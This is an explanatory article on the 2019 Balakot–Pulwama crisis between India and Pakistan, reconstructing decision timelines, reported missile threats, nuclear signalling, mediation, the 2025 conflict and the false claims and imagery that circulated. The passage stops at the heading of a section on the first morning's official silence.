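# The 2019 Balakot–Pulwama crisis and the debate over AI, decision time and escalation in South Asia

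## What happened in February 2019, and how long did each decision take?

The 2019 Balakot–Pulwama crisis was a confrontation between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. It began on 14 February 2019, when a suicide bomber attacked an Indian paramilitary convoy in Pulwama district, and ended on 1 March, when Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot. In between, the two air forces bombed across the border for the first time since the war of 1971. Both countries had acquired nuclear weapons since that war.

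India and Pakistan have contested Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947, and their first war over it left the territory divided. The Line of Control, the de facto border, separates the Pakistani-administered north-west from the Indian-administered south-east. Militants have fought an insurgency on the Indian side since 1989, and India accuses Pakistan of sheltering them.

Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. As far as outsiders can tell, neither keeps them ready to fire: analysts believe that both store their warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Moeed Yusuf (2019), in *The Pulwama Crisis*, calls this a major buffer against swift escalation to the nuclear level. In a later study, Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, add that either side would have to take several preparatory steps before it could credibly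 threaten nuclear use. They found no public evidence that Pakistan started on those steps in any crisis they examined. (Yusuf went on to serve as Pakistan's National Security Adviser, which is worth remembering where the two praise Pakistani restraint.)

An earlier episode shaped what both governments expected. In September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir. India then announced that its special forces had crossed the Line of Control and hit targets on the other side. Pakistan denied that any raid had happened and took foreign ambassadors to the alleged site to prove it. The denial meant Pakistan did not have to respond. But in Yusuf's reading, it also encouraged India to think that Pakistan would not retaliate for a strike, and left Pakistan's leaders afraid that failing to respond to another would set a precedent.

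Here, *escalation* means a move by either side to more violent, deeper or wider use of force. *Decision time* is the time leaders have between learning of an event and having to respond, during which they must both check what happened and argue about what to do. *Warning time* is the time between detecting an attack and its arrival, which for a missile cannot exceed the flight time. *Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance* (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary, for instance from satellites or radar aircraft. A *decision-support system* is software that combines such data and offers assessments, targets or options to a human who decides. How much such a system could help or harm in a crisis depends partly on how much time the humans have without it, so the timing of events in 2019 matters.

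### The events by the clock

Pakistani time is half an hour behind Indian time, which confuses accounts of the crisis. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner (its ambassador) in Islamabad, recalls in *Pulwama* that he flew back to Delhi and arrived thirty minutes late for his first crisis meeting because he was still on Pakistani time. Times below are Indian unless marked otherwise.

At about 3.15 p.m. on 14 February, Adil Ahmad Dar, a young local man, drove a car full of explosives into a convoy of India's Central Reserve Police Force. Bisaria and most other sources put the death toll at 40, Yusuf and Zeb put it at 44, and Jeffrey Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, puts it at 46. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. India held Pakistan responsible, and Pakistan denied any part in it.

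India carried out its air strike in the early hours of 26 February. Air Marshal C. Harikumar, who headed India's Western Air Command and oversaw the operation, wrote in The Week's *Hit and run* (2020) that the first bomb hit at 3.28 a.m., or 2.58 a.m. in Pakistan. A Pakistani account, Defence Journal's *Pulwama From Bluster to a Whimper* (2019), puts the bomb release at about 2.45 a.m. Pakistani time, some thirteen minutes before the impact Harikumar describes. Mirage 2000 jets had flown more than 1,500 km from Gwalior in central India, refuelling on the way, while a decoy group drew Pakistani fighters south. The target was a hilltop site near Balakot, in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. India said it was a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp, but what the bombs hit is still disputed. The location mattered as much as the damage because Balakot is outside Kashmir. India's Ministry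 of External Affairs nevertheless described the raid as a "non-military preemptive action".

Pakistan replied in daylight on 27 February. In Harikumar's timeline, an Indian control centre warned of unusual air activity over Pakistan at 9.42 a.m., the first group of attackers appeared on one axis at 9.58, and that group neared the Line of Control at around 10.06. In the Pakistani account, converted to Indian time, the strike force filled Indian radar screens at 9.50 and a Pakistani F-16 fired the first air-to-air missile at 10.06. Bisaria puts the raid at "around 9.30 a.m.", which fits the other two accounts only if he was again using Pakistani time. The Pakistani jets released their bombs near Indian military sites and turned back.

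An air battle followed. Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman took off from Srinagar in a MiG-21 at 10.03. His controllers ordered him to turn back, but Pakistani jamming blocked the order, and a missile hit his aircraft. According to Pakistan, he was parachuting down on its side of the Line of Control at about 10.27. Villagers beat him before soldiers took him into custody. Each side also claimed to have shot down other aircraft, which the other side denied. An Indian missile battery shot down one of India's own helicopters.

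On the afternoon of 28 February, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, told parliament that the pilot would go home. He nearly left it out. According to Bisaria, who was watching on television in Delhi, Khan finished the speech, sat down, and had to get up again to make the announcement. Business Standard's *Pak to release IAF pilot tomorrow* (2019) reported the news at 4.55 p.m. The handover took place at the Wagah border crossing the next evening, several hours late. The Wire's *Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman Returns to India* timed it at 9.22 p.m., and DW's *Pakistan returns captured pilot to India* (2019) put it shortly before 9 p.m. local time. The two reports agree, because Pakistan is half an hour behind India.

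These times give the following intervals.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing to Indian air strike | 14 Feb, 3.15 p.m. | 26 Feb, 3.28 a.m. | 12 days by the calendar, about 11½ by the clock |
| Indian air strike to Pakistani reply | 26 Feb, 3.28 a.m. | 27 Feb, about 10 a.m. | about 30 hours |
| Pilot's capture to announced release | 27 Feb, about 10.30 a.m. | 28 Feb, by 4.55 p.m. | just over a day (about 30 hours) |
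| Announcement to handover | 28 Feb, by 4.55 p.m. | 1 March, 9.22 p.m. | just over a day (about 28 hours) |

The times given in the sources differ by minutes, and in one or two places by perhaps half an hour. These differences don't change the scale of the intervals.

### What filled the time

India had a military option within hours of the bombing. In ThePrint's *Inside story of attack on Balakot*, Harikumar recalls that the chief of the air force phoned at about 6 p.m. that day to ask whether he was ready, and he said he was. The air force had been preparing on and off since 2002 for strikes on camps inside Pakistan, and his command briefed the chief on options before the cabinet's security committee met the next morning. The National Security Adviser, the service chiefs and the foreign intelligence agency settled on Balakot on 18 February, four days after the bombing.

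The remaining eight days were spent on preparation, concealment and waiting for a convenient date. Planners wanted to wait until an international air show in Bengaluru ended on 24 February. They obtained new pictures of the site, although cloud interfered with the satellite imagery, and rechecked the coordinates. Crews practised the strike on a simulator and flew a partial rehearsal. The air force ordered a routine inspection of the Gwalior base to explain the activity there, and on the evening before the raid about eighty senior officers attended Harikumar's retirement dinner as though nothing unusual were planned. Harikumar left the exact date to the politicians, who chose 26 February, though he knew the weather would be better two days later.

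Meanwhile, diplomats worked mostly without knowing about the military plan. India's foreign secretary briefed the envoys of 25 countries on 15 February, and the government withdrew Pakistan's trade privileges and compiled a dossier on the attack. Bisaria writes that the army chief told him a strike was coming, and that he himself kept this from his colleagues in the foreign ministry so that they could continue planning without knowing about it. In Pakistan, Khan offered on 19 February to act on any evidence India supplied, and warned that Pakistan would retaliate if attacked. India's government was under a lot of political pressure, with an election weeks away, but it could choose when to act because no incoming attack set a deadline.

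Pakistan's thirty hours, by contrast, began with a surprise. The Wire's *Indian Planes Were Inside Pakistan for Just Four Minutes, Pak Army Claims* (2019) reports the Pakistani military spokesman's statement that the Indian approach, the Pakistani challenge and the Indian withdrawal took four minutes. Leaders in Islamabad could not have met in that time. When the Indian planes left, it was still dark, and Pakistan's leaders did not know what the bombs had hit or whether more were coming.

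Pakistan's leaders made what Yusuf and Zeb describe as "an explicit decision to wait until daylight" to see how far the strike had extended and what it had damaged. Yusuf and Zeb also explain why the leaders might have acted sooner. Pakistan believed that the type of aircraft India had used was dual-capable, meaning able to carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Its arrival at night, deep inside the country, could have looked like an attempt to destroy Pakistan's forces before they could be used. Leaders who read it that way might have retaliated at once against the intruding aircraft and other military targets in India.

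Statements made at the time support this account. On 26 February the defence minister, Pervez Khattak, told reporters, in a clip quoted by NDTV, that the air force was ready but that in the dark "they could not gauge the extent of the damage". Khan gave the same reason on television the next day. ARY News' *Pakistan ready for dialogue, had no choice but to retaliate* quotes him as saying that any action without knowing the damage "would have been irresponsible". Both men had a motive to give this reason, since the alternative explanation was that Indian jets had left before the air force could stop them. It seems likely that the air force missed its chance to intercept and that the leadership then chose not to respond without knowing the damage.

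Waiting for first light accounts for only three or four of the thirty hours. Meetings took up most of the following day. According to unnamed Pakistani sources in The News' *How Pak-India war was prevented after Pakistan counter strike, Abhinandan capture* (2025), the top commanders met at army headquarters, and civilian and military officials then considered several options at the prime minister's office. They approved a strike in which the air force would lock on to five targets, photograph them and drop its weapons 500 yards to one side. They also chose to strike in daylight. That evening the military spokesman promised India a "surprise" and announced that the National Command Authority, the body that decides on Pakistan's nuclear weapons, would meet the next day.

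Pakistan also waited through a second night, this time by plan. Defence Journal says the delay gave Pakistan a tactical advantage, because India expected the strike overnight, flew heavy patrols until dawn, and relaxed when the sun came up. Harikumar says instead that Indian air defences were on full alert that morning. Even so, the alert gave India little to act on, because several of the Pakistani airfields lie close to the border, training flights from them are routine, and some of the jets flew at medium height with their identification signals on to look ordinary. India had about sixteen minutes between the 9.42 warning and the first attackers' appearance, and for part of that time its controllers could not be sure they were watching an attack. Officers in control rooms handled the response, since there was far too little time to put the question to a cabinet.

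The day between Varthaman's capture and the announcement of his release was spent mostly on diplomacy, amid reported missile threats from both sides. Pakistan's foreign secretary called in the American, British and French ambassadors on the afternoon of 27 February. Around midnight, Pakistan's high commissioner rang Bisaria to say that Khan wished to speak to the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and was told that Modi was not available. Accounts differ slightly on when Pakistan decided to release the pilot. According to Bisaria, the American and British envoys told Delhi overnight that he would be returned. The sources in The News say the decision came the following morning, after two friendly governments telephoned the army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, who then suggested the release to Khan. In either account, there was time to exchange several rounds of messages through third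 countries and to reconsider.

### Minutes of flight

Missiles would have left much less time to decide. Lewis, who directs a nonproliferation programme at the James Martin Center in the United States, estimates that a nuclear-armed Shaheen missile fired from inside Pakistan would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes. India's Pralay, which was still in development in 2019, would reach Islamabad in under six. A flatter flight path could shorten both times. A Soviet intercontinental missile needed about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and the Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days.

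No leader would have the full flight time to decide. Sensors have to register the launch, officers have to rule out a false alarm and work out where the missile is heading, and someone has to find the prime minister. Any order then has to travel back down the same chain. If detection and checking took four minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, an Indian prime minister would have three left for everything else. Lewis thinks even this is optimistic, and judges it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile arrived. Pakistan's thirty hours were roughly 250 times as long as the Shaheen's flight.

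Each long interval in the table followed an event that was already over. The convoy had been hit, the bombs had fallen, or the pilot was in custody. Waiting was politically uncomfortable, but the side that waited could still respond. Pakistan's air force was as capable at ten o'clock on Wednesday as it had been at three on Tuesday morning. Warning time starts to govern decisions when leaders believe they must act before an attack that might destroy their weapons or kill them. They can come to believe this before anyone has fired. Lewis argues that India in particular may feel pressed to strike while Pakistan's missiles are still in their garrisons, or to kill Pakistan's leaders before they can order the missiles to disperse.

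Storing nuclear warheads apart from missiles slows a nuclear launch, because bringing them together adds steps, and each step is a chance to stop. It does not delay the launch of conventional missiles, which each side was reportedly considering on the evening of 27 February. A leader facing an incoming dual-capable missile would have had six or seven minutes at most, and the missile's radar track would not have shown whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional.

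## How near did the crisis come to missile fire, and what did each side learn?

Neither side fired a missile in February 2019. How close they came is hard to establish, because most of what outsiders know about the evening of 27 February comes from unnamed officials or from people with a reason to make their own government look resolute or calm.

### The missile threats

Reuters published the first detailed account in March 2019, and the South China Morning Post ran it as *Kashmir conflict*. Reuters's sources in Delhi, Islamabad and Washington said India threatened to fire at least six missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan promised to answer "three times over". A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat in Islamabad separately confirmed the threat of six missiles, but neither said who had delivered or received it. The sources also described a call that evening between Ajit Doval, India's National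 Security Adviser, and Asim Munir, then head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency. Doval reportedly told Munir that the pilot's capture would not make India drop its campaign against militants, and that India was ready to escalate. That was a threat, though not necessarily one about missiles. An Indian official told Reuters that India was not aware of any missile threat to Pakistan.

Bisaria's account of events on the Pakistani side is second-hand, based on what a diplomat from a Western or other big power later reconstructed for him. At 5.45 p.m. (presumably Pakistani time), Pakistan's foreign secretary, Tehmina Janjua, interrupted a meeting with the American, British and French ambassadors to read out a message from the army. It said that India had pointed nine missiles at Pakistan and might launch them at any time that day. She asked the ambassadors to alert their capitals and to get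 India to hold back. One of them suggested telling India directly. Later that evening a Pakistani official summoned Bisaria's deputy and told him that such a launch would amount to open war. Khan then tried to reach Modi at midnight. Pakistan's military did not brief the press about the missiles until 4 March, so the warning that night was probably meant for governments, not the public.

Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, gives a slightly different version in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), in which Janjua reported that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Sood adds that India's Prithvi missile family can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but that by 2019 its shortest-range version carried only conventional ones, as India had announced in 2013. Pakistan might not have relied on that announcement. Writing in 2022 for the Stimson Center, a Washington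 think tank, Brigadier Imran Hassan of the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons, argued that Pakistan could easily have taken even conventional missiles for a pre-emptive attack or a nuclear strike.

Yusuf and Zeb have come across several versions of the episode. In one, the US National Security Adviser, John Bolton, warned Islamabad that India would strike unless Pakistan released the pilot by a deadline. In another, Pakistan learned of the plan through its own intelligence and told the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The first version describes an ultimatum, while the second describes preparations that India may not have wanted Pakistan to see. Either way, Pakistan told India that it knew of the plan and would hit back hard. Its forces had selected military targets in India for conventional strikes. Some Pakistani leaders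 worried that Modi might fire anyway to escape his political embarrassment over the pilot, but most expected India to be deterred.

The accounts agree that on the evening of 27 February Pakistan told Western governments it expected an Indian missile attack, and that India told some of the same governments it would escalate if the pilot was harmed. American officials spoke to both sides, and Reuters found no suggestion that the missiles were anything other than conventional. India's denial has become less credible. Modi said in a campaign speech that without the pilot's release there would have been a "night of bloodshed", and Bisaria later told an interviewer that Pakistan had faced a credible threat of missile use.

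The number of missiles and the claim that India had readied them rest mainly on Pakistani and unnamed sources, and the reported promise of a threefold reply rests largely on the one Pakistani minister. None of the accounts establishes that India's leaders had decided to fire. Pakistan also had a reason to raise the alarm, because doing so brought in outsiders. In mid-April it summoned Western diplomats again to warn of an imminent Indian attack, which never came. The diplomats thought Pakistan was genuinely frightened, and Bisaria suspects that it also saw false alarms as a form of insurance. Both could have been true in February as well. It seems likely that India made some preparations and didn't mind Pakistan finding out, because the threat could put pressure on Pakistan only if Pakistan knew about it.

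### Did either side prepare nuclear weapons?

Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, gave a much more alarming account in his memoir, in a passage that Bisaria quotes. Pompeo recalls a night-time call from his Indian counterpart, who believed that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons for a strike and said that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo then reached General Bajwa, Pakistan's army chief, who denied it and said he believed that India was preparing its own nuclear weapons. Pompeo writes that American officials needed "a few hours" to convince each side that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war.

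Bisaria thinks Pompeo overstated both the danger and the American role in ending it. Sood also suspects some exaggeration but considers the American intervention critical. Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence of Pakistani nuclear preparations, which counts against the Indian fear that Pompeo reports. They also write that Pakistan's decision-makers saw no real threat of India fitting nuclear warheads to its missiles, which is hard to reconcile with what Bajwa supposedly told Pompeo. But they accept that American officials reassured each side about the other's nuclear intentions, so that part of Pompeo's memoir has some support.

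Sood suggests a way to reconcile these accounts. Mentioning nuclear weapons to an American was a reliable way to get Washington's attention, so officials in Delhi and Islamabad may have exaggerated the nuclear danger to Pompeo.

Governments hide the movement of warheads, so a lack of public evidence is also a fairly weak sign that none were moved. Yusuf and Zeb's finding covers only Pakistan. After the crisis, reports emerged that India had sent the *Arihant*, a submarine built to carry nuclear missiles, to sea. Hassan writes in his Stimson Center essay that Pakistan saw this as a step towards a pre-emptive strike. India could equally have wanted to protect its ability to retaliate, because a submarine on patrol is hard to find and destroy. If the *Arihant* carried armed missiles, the practice of storing warheads separately from missiles would not have slowed a launch from it.

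Pakistan's most public nuclear gesture was a meeting of its National Command Authority. Bisaria dates the meeting to 26 February, within hours of the Indian air strike, while Yusuf and Zeb date it to 27 February, the day after a meeting of the broader National Security Committee. The later date is more likely because it fits the military spokesman's announcement on the evening of 26 February. Bisaria may have confused the announcement with the meeting. Sood reads the meeting as an attempt to raise the stakes after the pilot's capture, but Pakistan had scheduled it before the capture. The spokesman reportedly said, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means", and Yusuf and Zeb consider this the nearest thing to a nuclear signal in the crisis. Pakistan issued no press release after the meeting.

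On this evidence, the crisis probably came close to conventional missile strikes but stayed much further from nuclear use. How much further is uncertain because, if Hassan is right, a conventional strike might have looked like the start of a nuclear attack.

### Why Pakistan released the pilot

Indian officials say that Pakistan gave way to coercion. India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, told the American and British governments that India would escalate if Varthaman came to any harm, and might also escalate if the dispute went to the Security Council. India sent similar messages through Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Bisaria also cites a Pakistani member of parliament who remembered the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, sweating and shaking at a closed meeting about the release.

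Pakistani officials say they released the captured Indian pilot from a position of strength. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistan had shown that it could answer an Indian strike and wanted to stop there, and its leaders also thought that Modi needed a way out. Yusuf and Zeb quote Brigadier Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, who called the release "a deliberate de-escalatory move, not a concession". But they grant that the danger of escalation and American prodding must have played a part.

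The sources in the South China Morning Post report credit American mediation above all, citing Bolton's phone call with Doval during the night of 27 February and Pompeo's later calls to both sides. The Pakistani minister added that China and the Emirates had intervened. On the morning of 28 February, hours before Khan spoke in parliament, President Trump told reporters in Hanoi that he expected the crisis to end soon. Washington evidently knew that something was coming, but it could have known this without causing it.

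These explanations are compatible. During the Kargil conflict in 1999, Pakistan captured another Indian pilot, Flight Lieutenant Nachiketa, and returned him after eight days. Pakistan would therefore quite plausibly have returned Varthaman eventually, even without a missile threat or a call from Washington, but Khan announced his release unusually quickly. One precedent is limited evidence, but it suggests that the threats and telephone calls affected the timing of the release more than the decision to release him.

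American help also came late. Bolton had reportedly backed India's right to self-defence before the air strike, and Pompeo afterwards described the strike as counter-terrorism. American officials then urged Pakistan not to retaliate, but it retaliated without telling them. The Stimson Center's *Pulwama/Balakot and The Evolving Role of Third Parties in India-Pakistan Crises* (2020) attributes the end of the crisis more to the pilot's return, which offered a fortunate way out, than to sustained American engagement, though it notes that many US officials say they were active in private from the start. Most of the analysts at a Stimson Center workshop in September 2019 also thought luck played some part. One disagreed and argued that both governments had deliberately stopped once they had what they wanted. But luck must have played some part, because Pakistan would have had nobody to send back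 if the villagers who beat Varthaman had killed him.

### Two claims of victory

Many in India concluded that it could use limited force against a nuclear-armed neighbour. In March 2020 the Indian army chief said that a country that could "play the escalatory game with skill" could gain the upper hand in short bouts of fighting that need not lead to war. The air force chief said much the same about air strikes. India also became less afraid of foreign involvement. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) described Modi's advisers as confident that they could turn international worry about escalation into pressure on Pakistan. Ashley Tellis (2019), also at Carnegie, wanted the United States to apply that pressure relentlessly, and warned of continuing crises if Pakistan did not crack down on jihadi groups. Some in India do not accept that the crisis was a victory. Six years after it,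 The Caravan's *The Balakot Misdirection* dismissed the triumphant version as propaganda.

Many in Pakistan saw the crisis as proof that the country could answer an Indian attack and that its nuclear weapons still worked as a deterrent. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who had long overseen the nuclear arsenal, said in February 2020 that Pakistan's policy towards a limited Indian attack was "Quid Pro Quo Plus", meaning a response somewhat larger than the attack. He thought nuclear weapons had kept India from going beyond a single air strike.

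India can point out that Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent the strike on Balakot, and Pakistan can point out that India did not carry out another. But nobody can tell from one episode why India stopped. The two lessons are dangerous together because, according to an Indian perspective that the Stimson Center published in 2022, India thinks it can control escalation with its stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan thinks it can do so with its nuclear weapons. If both act on that belief, at least one of them will find that it cannot.

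At a 2019 Stimson Center workshop, analysts split into an Indian and a Pakistani team and estimated how a future crisis would unfold. They called the hard part the "move three dilemma". After India retaliates for a terrorist attack and Pakistan replies, the next move leads either to a way out or to a wider war. The Indian team tended to expect a way out, and the Pakistani team expected further escalation. Indian participants objected to this count because they considered the terrorist attack move one. If the two sides can't agree on who started the crisis, they will struggle to agree on who may make the final move. The workshop concluded that states can draw lessons from a crisis that make them more willing to take risks.

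Domestic politics adds to this. On the fifth anniversary of Balakot, a Stimson Center essay warned that Indian leaders had praised the strike so often that holding back after the next attack would be politically costly, even if it were wiser. The essay called this a "commitment trap."

The 2022 Indian perspective argues that fears of a swift slide into nuclear war are overblown, because both governments used public statements to signal where they meant to stop. For example, India called the Balakot raid "non-military", and Pakistan said that its reply had avoided military targets and that it had no intention of escalating.

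Sood doubts that such signals are enough. For a crisis to end, both governments need something they can present as a success. During a crisis, they tend not to use their established channels for dialogue, and angry rhetoric makes concessions harder. He concludes that they need outside help to end it. This is a notable position for a former Indian diplomat, since India has long publicly opposed mediation.

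A suitable outside mediator may not exist. One analyst at the Stimson workshop said mediation succeeds only if both sides want it, the mediator has leverage, and both sides see the mediator as reasonably impartial. The United States arguably had the leverage, but participants thought the other two conditions were not met. Some also worried about moral hazard, because a government that expects Washington to step in before a crisis escalates too far may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

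### The test of May 2025

The next major crisis began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites, including two in the Pakistani heartland of Punjab. Sood recounts that India then told Pakistan's director general of military operations that its strikes were over unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft. Sood thinks both sides could have declared success and stopped at that point, but Pakistan said it would retaliate. The two sides exchanged drones and missiles over the next three nights. On the morning of 10 May India hit nine Pakistani military airfields, and a ceasefire took effect at 5 p.m.

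Christopher Clary's early study of the 2025 conflict, the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), records that India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, and that Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. The two countries had reportedly threatened each other with missile strikes in 2019, but carried them out only in 2025.

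The 2025 conflict partly supported India's lesson from 2019. India used far more force than at Balakot without setting off a nuclear war, and Clary found less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. But India did not control when the fighting ended, which went on for three more days after India announced on the first day that it was finished. Clary also concludes that each side was sometimes surprised by the other's choices and probably saw some replies as escalation that the other side meant to be proportionate. Pakistan showed again that it could retaliate, but its retaliation in 2019 had not deterred a much larger Indian attack in 2025.

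The ending fits Sood's argument fairly well. On 8 May the US vice president, JD Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". Within about a day, American officials had seen signs of further strikes and reports that Pakistan was about to convene its National Command Authority. Vance called Modi on 9 May. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, then called Asim Munir, the army chief, who had been intelligence chief in 2019, and afterwards both foreign ministers. There was again confusion about the National Command Authority. Pakistan's defence minister said it had not met, while Yusuf and Zeb write that the prime minister had called a meeting and then cancelled it.

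Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Pakistan thanked him, and India insisted that the two countries had settled it between themselves. India's account has some basis, since the ceasefire followed a direct conversation between the two directors general of military operations. But that conversation came after a night of American calls, and Clary judges that no other outside government was as effective as the United States. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) also lists third parties among the factors in the de-escalation, alongside stories that let each side save face.

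Both governments declared victory again. Beenish Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, compares crisis narratives because they may affect what happens next. Modi's account already included a policy on 12 May, when he said that India had only paused its operation, would treat terrorist attacks as acts of war, and would no longer distinguish between militants and the governments that sponsor them. Sood reads this as a warning to Pakistan's military that India may not confine its next retaliation to militant sites.

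## What did false and missing information do to the crisis?

Both governments told their publics in 2019 that they had won, and supported this with claims that outsiders could check. Several of those claims failed when checked. Journalists and social-media users also spread false pictures, and India made no official statement for most of the first morning, when people most wanted news. The false and missing information could have changed what leaders felt able to do.

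### What the bombs hit

On 26 February India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, said the raid had killed "a very large number" of Jaish-e-Mohammed militants, but he gave no figure. *India-Pakistan Standoff* (Sevea, 2019) traces the figures to Indian news outlets, which cited unnamed officials in reporting more than 300 dead, and to Amit Shah, president of the ruling party, who told an election rally that the strike had killed over 250. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, said the Indian pilots had dropped their bombs on empty ground and hurt nobody.

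Ghafoor posted photographs of the impact site, a patch of woodland. *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?*, from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, matched buildings and tree clusters in pictures from the ground to satellite images of a hilltop near the village of Jaba. The hilltop was the site of the religious school India had apparently targeted. The craters were about 100 metres from the nearest building.

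The Japan Times (2019) carried a Reuters report on sharper satellite images from 4 March, which showed at least six of the school's buildings still standing. The images were detailed enough to show objects 72 cm across. European Space Imaging's *PAKISTAN* describes an image with 50 cm resolution that shows no scorching and no large holes in the roofs.

Some Indians replied that the bombs were a type that carries less explosive, makes a small hole in the roof and kills the people inside without destroying the building. The Strategist's *India's strike on Balakot*, by researchers at an Australian defence institute, argues that even a reduced charge would have left damage visible from above. An Indian analyst cited in Military Periscope's *Imagery Shows Site Of Indian Strike Largely Intact* (2019) thought that the bombs had probably hit the site and that Pakistan had then repaired it. Such a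 quick repair is hard to believe, because the 50 cm image dates from the day after the raid.

The Australian researchers suggest that a single error affected three of the bombs, because all three missed by similar distances in almost the same direction. A GPS-guided bomb needs the target's height as well as its latitude and longitude, and it glides towards that point at a slant. In this region, heights above mean sea level differ by about 33 metres from heights in the model of the Earth that GPS uses. If planners confused the two, each bomb would have flown to a point about 33 metres above its target and carried on into the valley. The researchers accept that other mistakes could have had the same effect. ThePrint objected that the Indian air force would certainly have calibrated its systems and practised, which may be true but doesn't explain the craters.

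India has never published images of the damage. In NDTV's *Happy We Tackled Ghost Of Balakot* (2025), the head of its air force says that none were available, but he maintains that intelligence showed "huge damage". The public evidence strongly suggests that the strike missed. Pakistan was not fully open either. Mastoor (2020), in *Balakot Strikes*, quotes Nathan Ruser, one of the Australian researchers, as saying that local journalists photographed the craters but were not allowed into the school.

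### The aircraft and the pilots

India says Varthaman shot down a Pakistani F-16 before a missile hit his own MiG-21. According to ThePrint's *Haven’t counted Pakistan’s F-16s, says Pentagon after US magazine claimed it did*, the Indian air force cited electronic signatures and said Indian forces had confirmed ejections at two places at least 8 km apart. It also displayed pieces of an American missile that, in Pakistan's air force, only the F-16 can fire.

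The missile pieces are good evidence that Pakistan used F-16s, which it denied at the time. According to a Pakistani account in Defence Journal later that year, an F-16 fired the first shot. But the missile pieces don't show that Pakistan lost an F-16.

DFRLab's *IN DEPTH* (2019) is the most detailed check on the claimed loss of an F-16. A MiG-21 carries four missiles, and the analysts identified what they took to be the remains of all four in photographs of Varthaman's wrecked jet, including two R-73s, the type he had supposedly fired. If all four fell with the aircraft, he fired none. However, one R-73 appears only in a picture posted on Twitter on 17 March, and the analysts could not rule out that it was fake. They found no debris from an F-16. Williams, in *Beyond Posturing and Rhetoric*, suggests that Indian witnesses who reported a falling F-16 had seen Varthaman's jet.

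Two unnamed US officials told Foreign Policy magazine that an American count of Pakistan's F-16s found none missing. People often cite this count as decisive evidence against India's claim that Varthaman shot one down, but the Pentagon said it was not aware of any such count, and the State Department would not comment. India has kept to its claim and gave Varthaman a gallantry medal for shooting down the jet. On the public evidence, he probably did not shoot down an F-16.

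Pakistan's claim to have shot down two Indian jets is no better supported. DFRLab traced all the debris it could find to a single MiG-21. Unconfirmed reports identified the second jet as a Su-30, a larger fighter. In October 2019, India flew a Su-30 at an air force parade and said it was the jet Pakistan claimed to have shot down, flown by the same crew, according to NDTV's *On Air Force Day, IAF Disproves Pak Claim Of Shooting Down Sukhoi* (2019). Spectators could not verify which aircraft it was, but nobody has produced wreckage of a second jet.

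Pakistan's count of captured pilots changed within a day. Ghafoor first wrote that troops had arrested one pilot and that two more were in the area. He then said Pakistan held two, one of them wounded, and finally only one, according to DW's *Pakistan military 'shoots down' two Indian aircraft* (2019). Some Indian commentators still argue that the other man was a Pakistani who had ejected from the F-16. A simpler explanation is that officers received several reports of the same pilot and counted him more than once.

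### Old footage and false labels

False pictures and videos began to spread on the day of the Pulwama bombing. The Los Angeles Times lists many that fact-checkers exposed, usually by finding the original. One video said to show the car bomb came from Iraq, and another came from Syria. Footage said to show the Balakot strike came from a video game. A man presented as a wounded Indian soldier was Russian. Someone had altered a photograph to put the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi beside the suicide bomber. Pakistani television showed an Indian jet that had crashed in 2016 as if it had just come down.

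Mastoor gives two more examples of false posts. A Facebook group supporting Amit Shah posted pictures of ruins and bodies and claimed they showed the results of the air strike, but the Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced them to the 2005 Kashmir earthquake. In Pakistan, people shared a video of a supposed "second captured pilot". BOOM, another Indian fact-checking site, traced the video to a collision at the Bengaluru air show a week earlier.

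Other fakes took some engineering knowledge to expose. ANI, an Indian news agency, posted a picture of wreckage that it said was part of an F-16 engine. Bellingcat's *Falcon vs Bison* (2019) compared the wreckage with a real F-16 engine, which did not match, and with a MiG-21 wreck in a Croatian museum, which matched better. Another supposed F-16 part carried a serial number in the format that India uses on its MiG-21s.

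Some errors can be explained without dishonesty. Williams notes that many international outlets illustrated the loss of the MiG with footage of an Indian helicopter crash, even though a rotor blade stuck out of the wreckage and the guards were Indian. But Williams also wrongly described the crash as an accident unrelated to the air battle, because India had not yet admitted that its own missile had brought the helicopter down.

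The Indian police force that had lost men at Pulwama set up a team of twelve to check stories and asked its 300,000 members to report suspicious posts. The team debunked about 20 stories in the first days, including one about thirteen dead sniffer dogs.

### The silent morning

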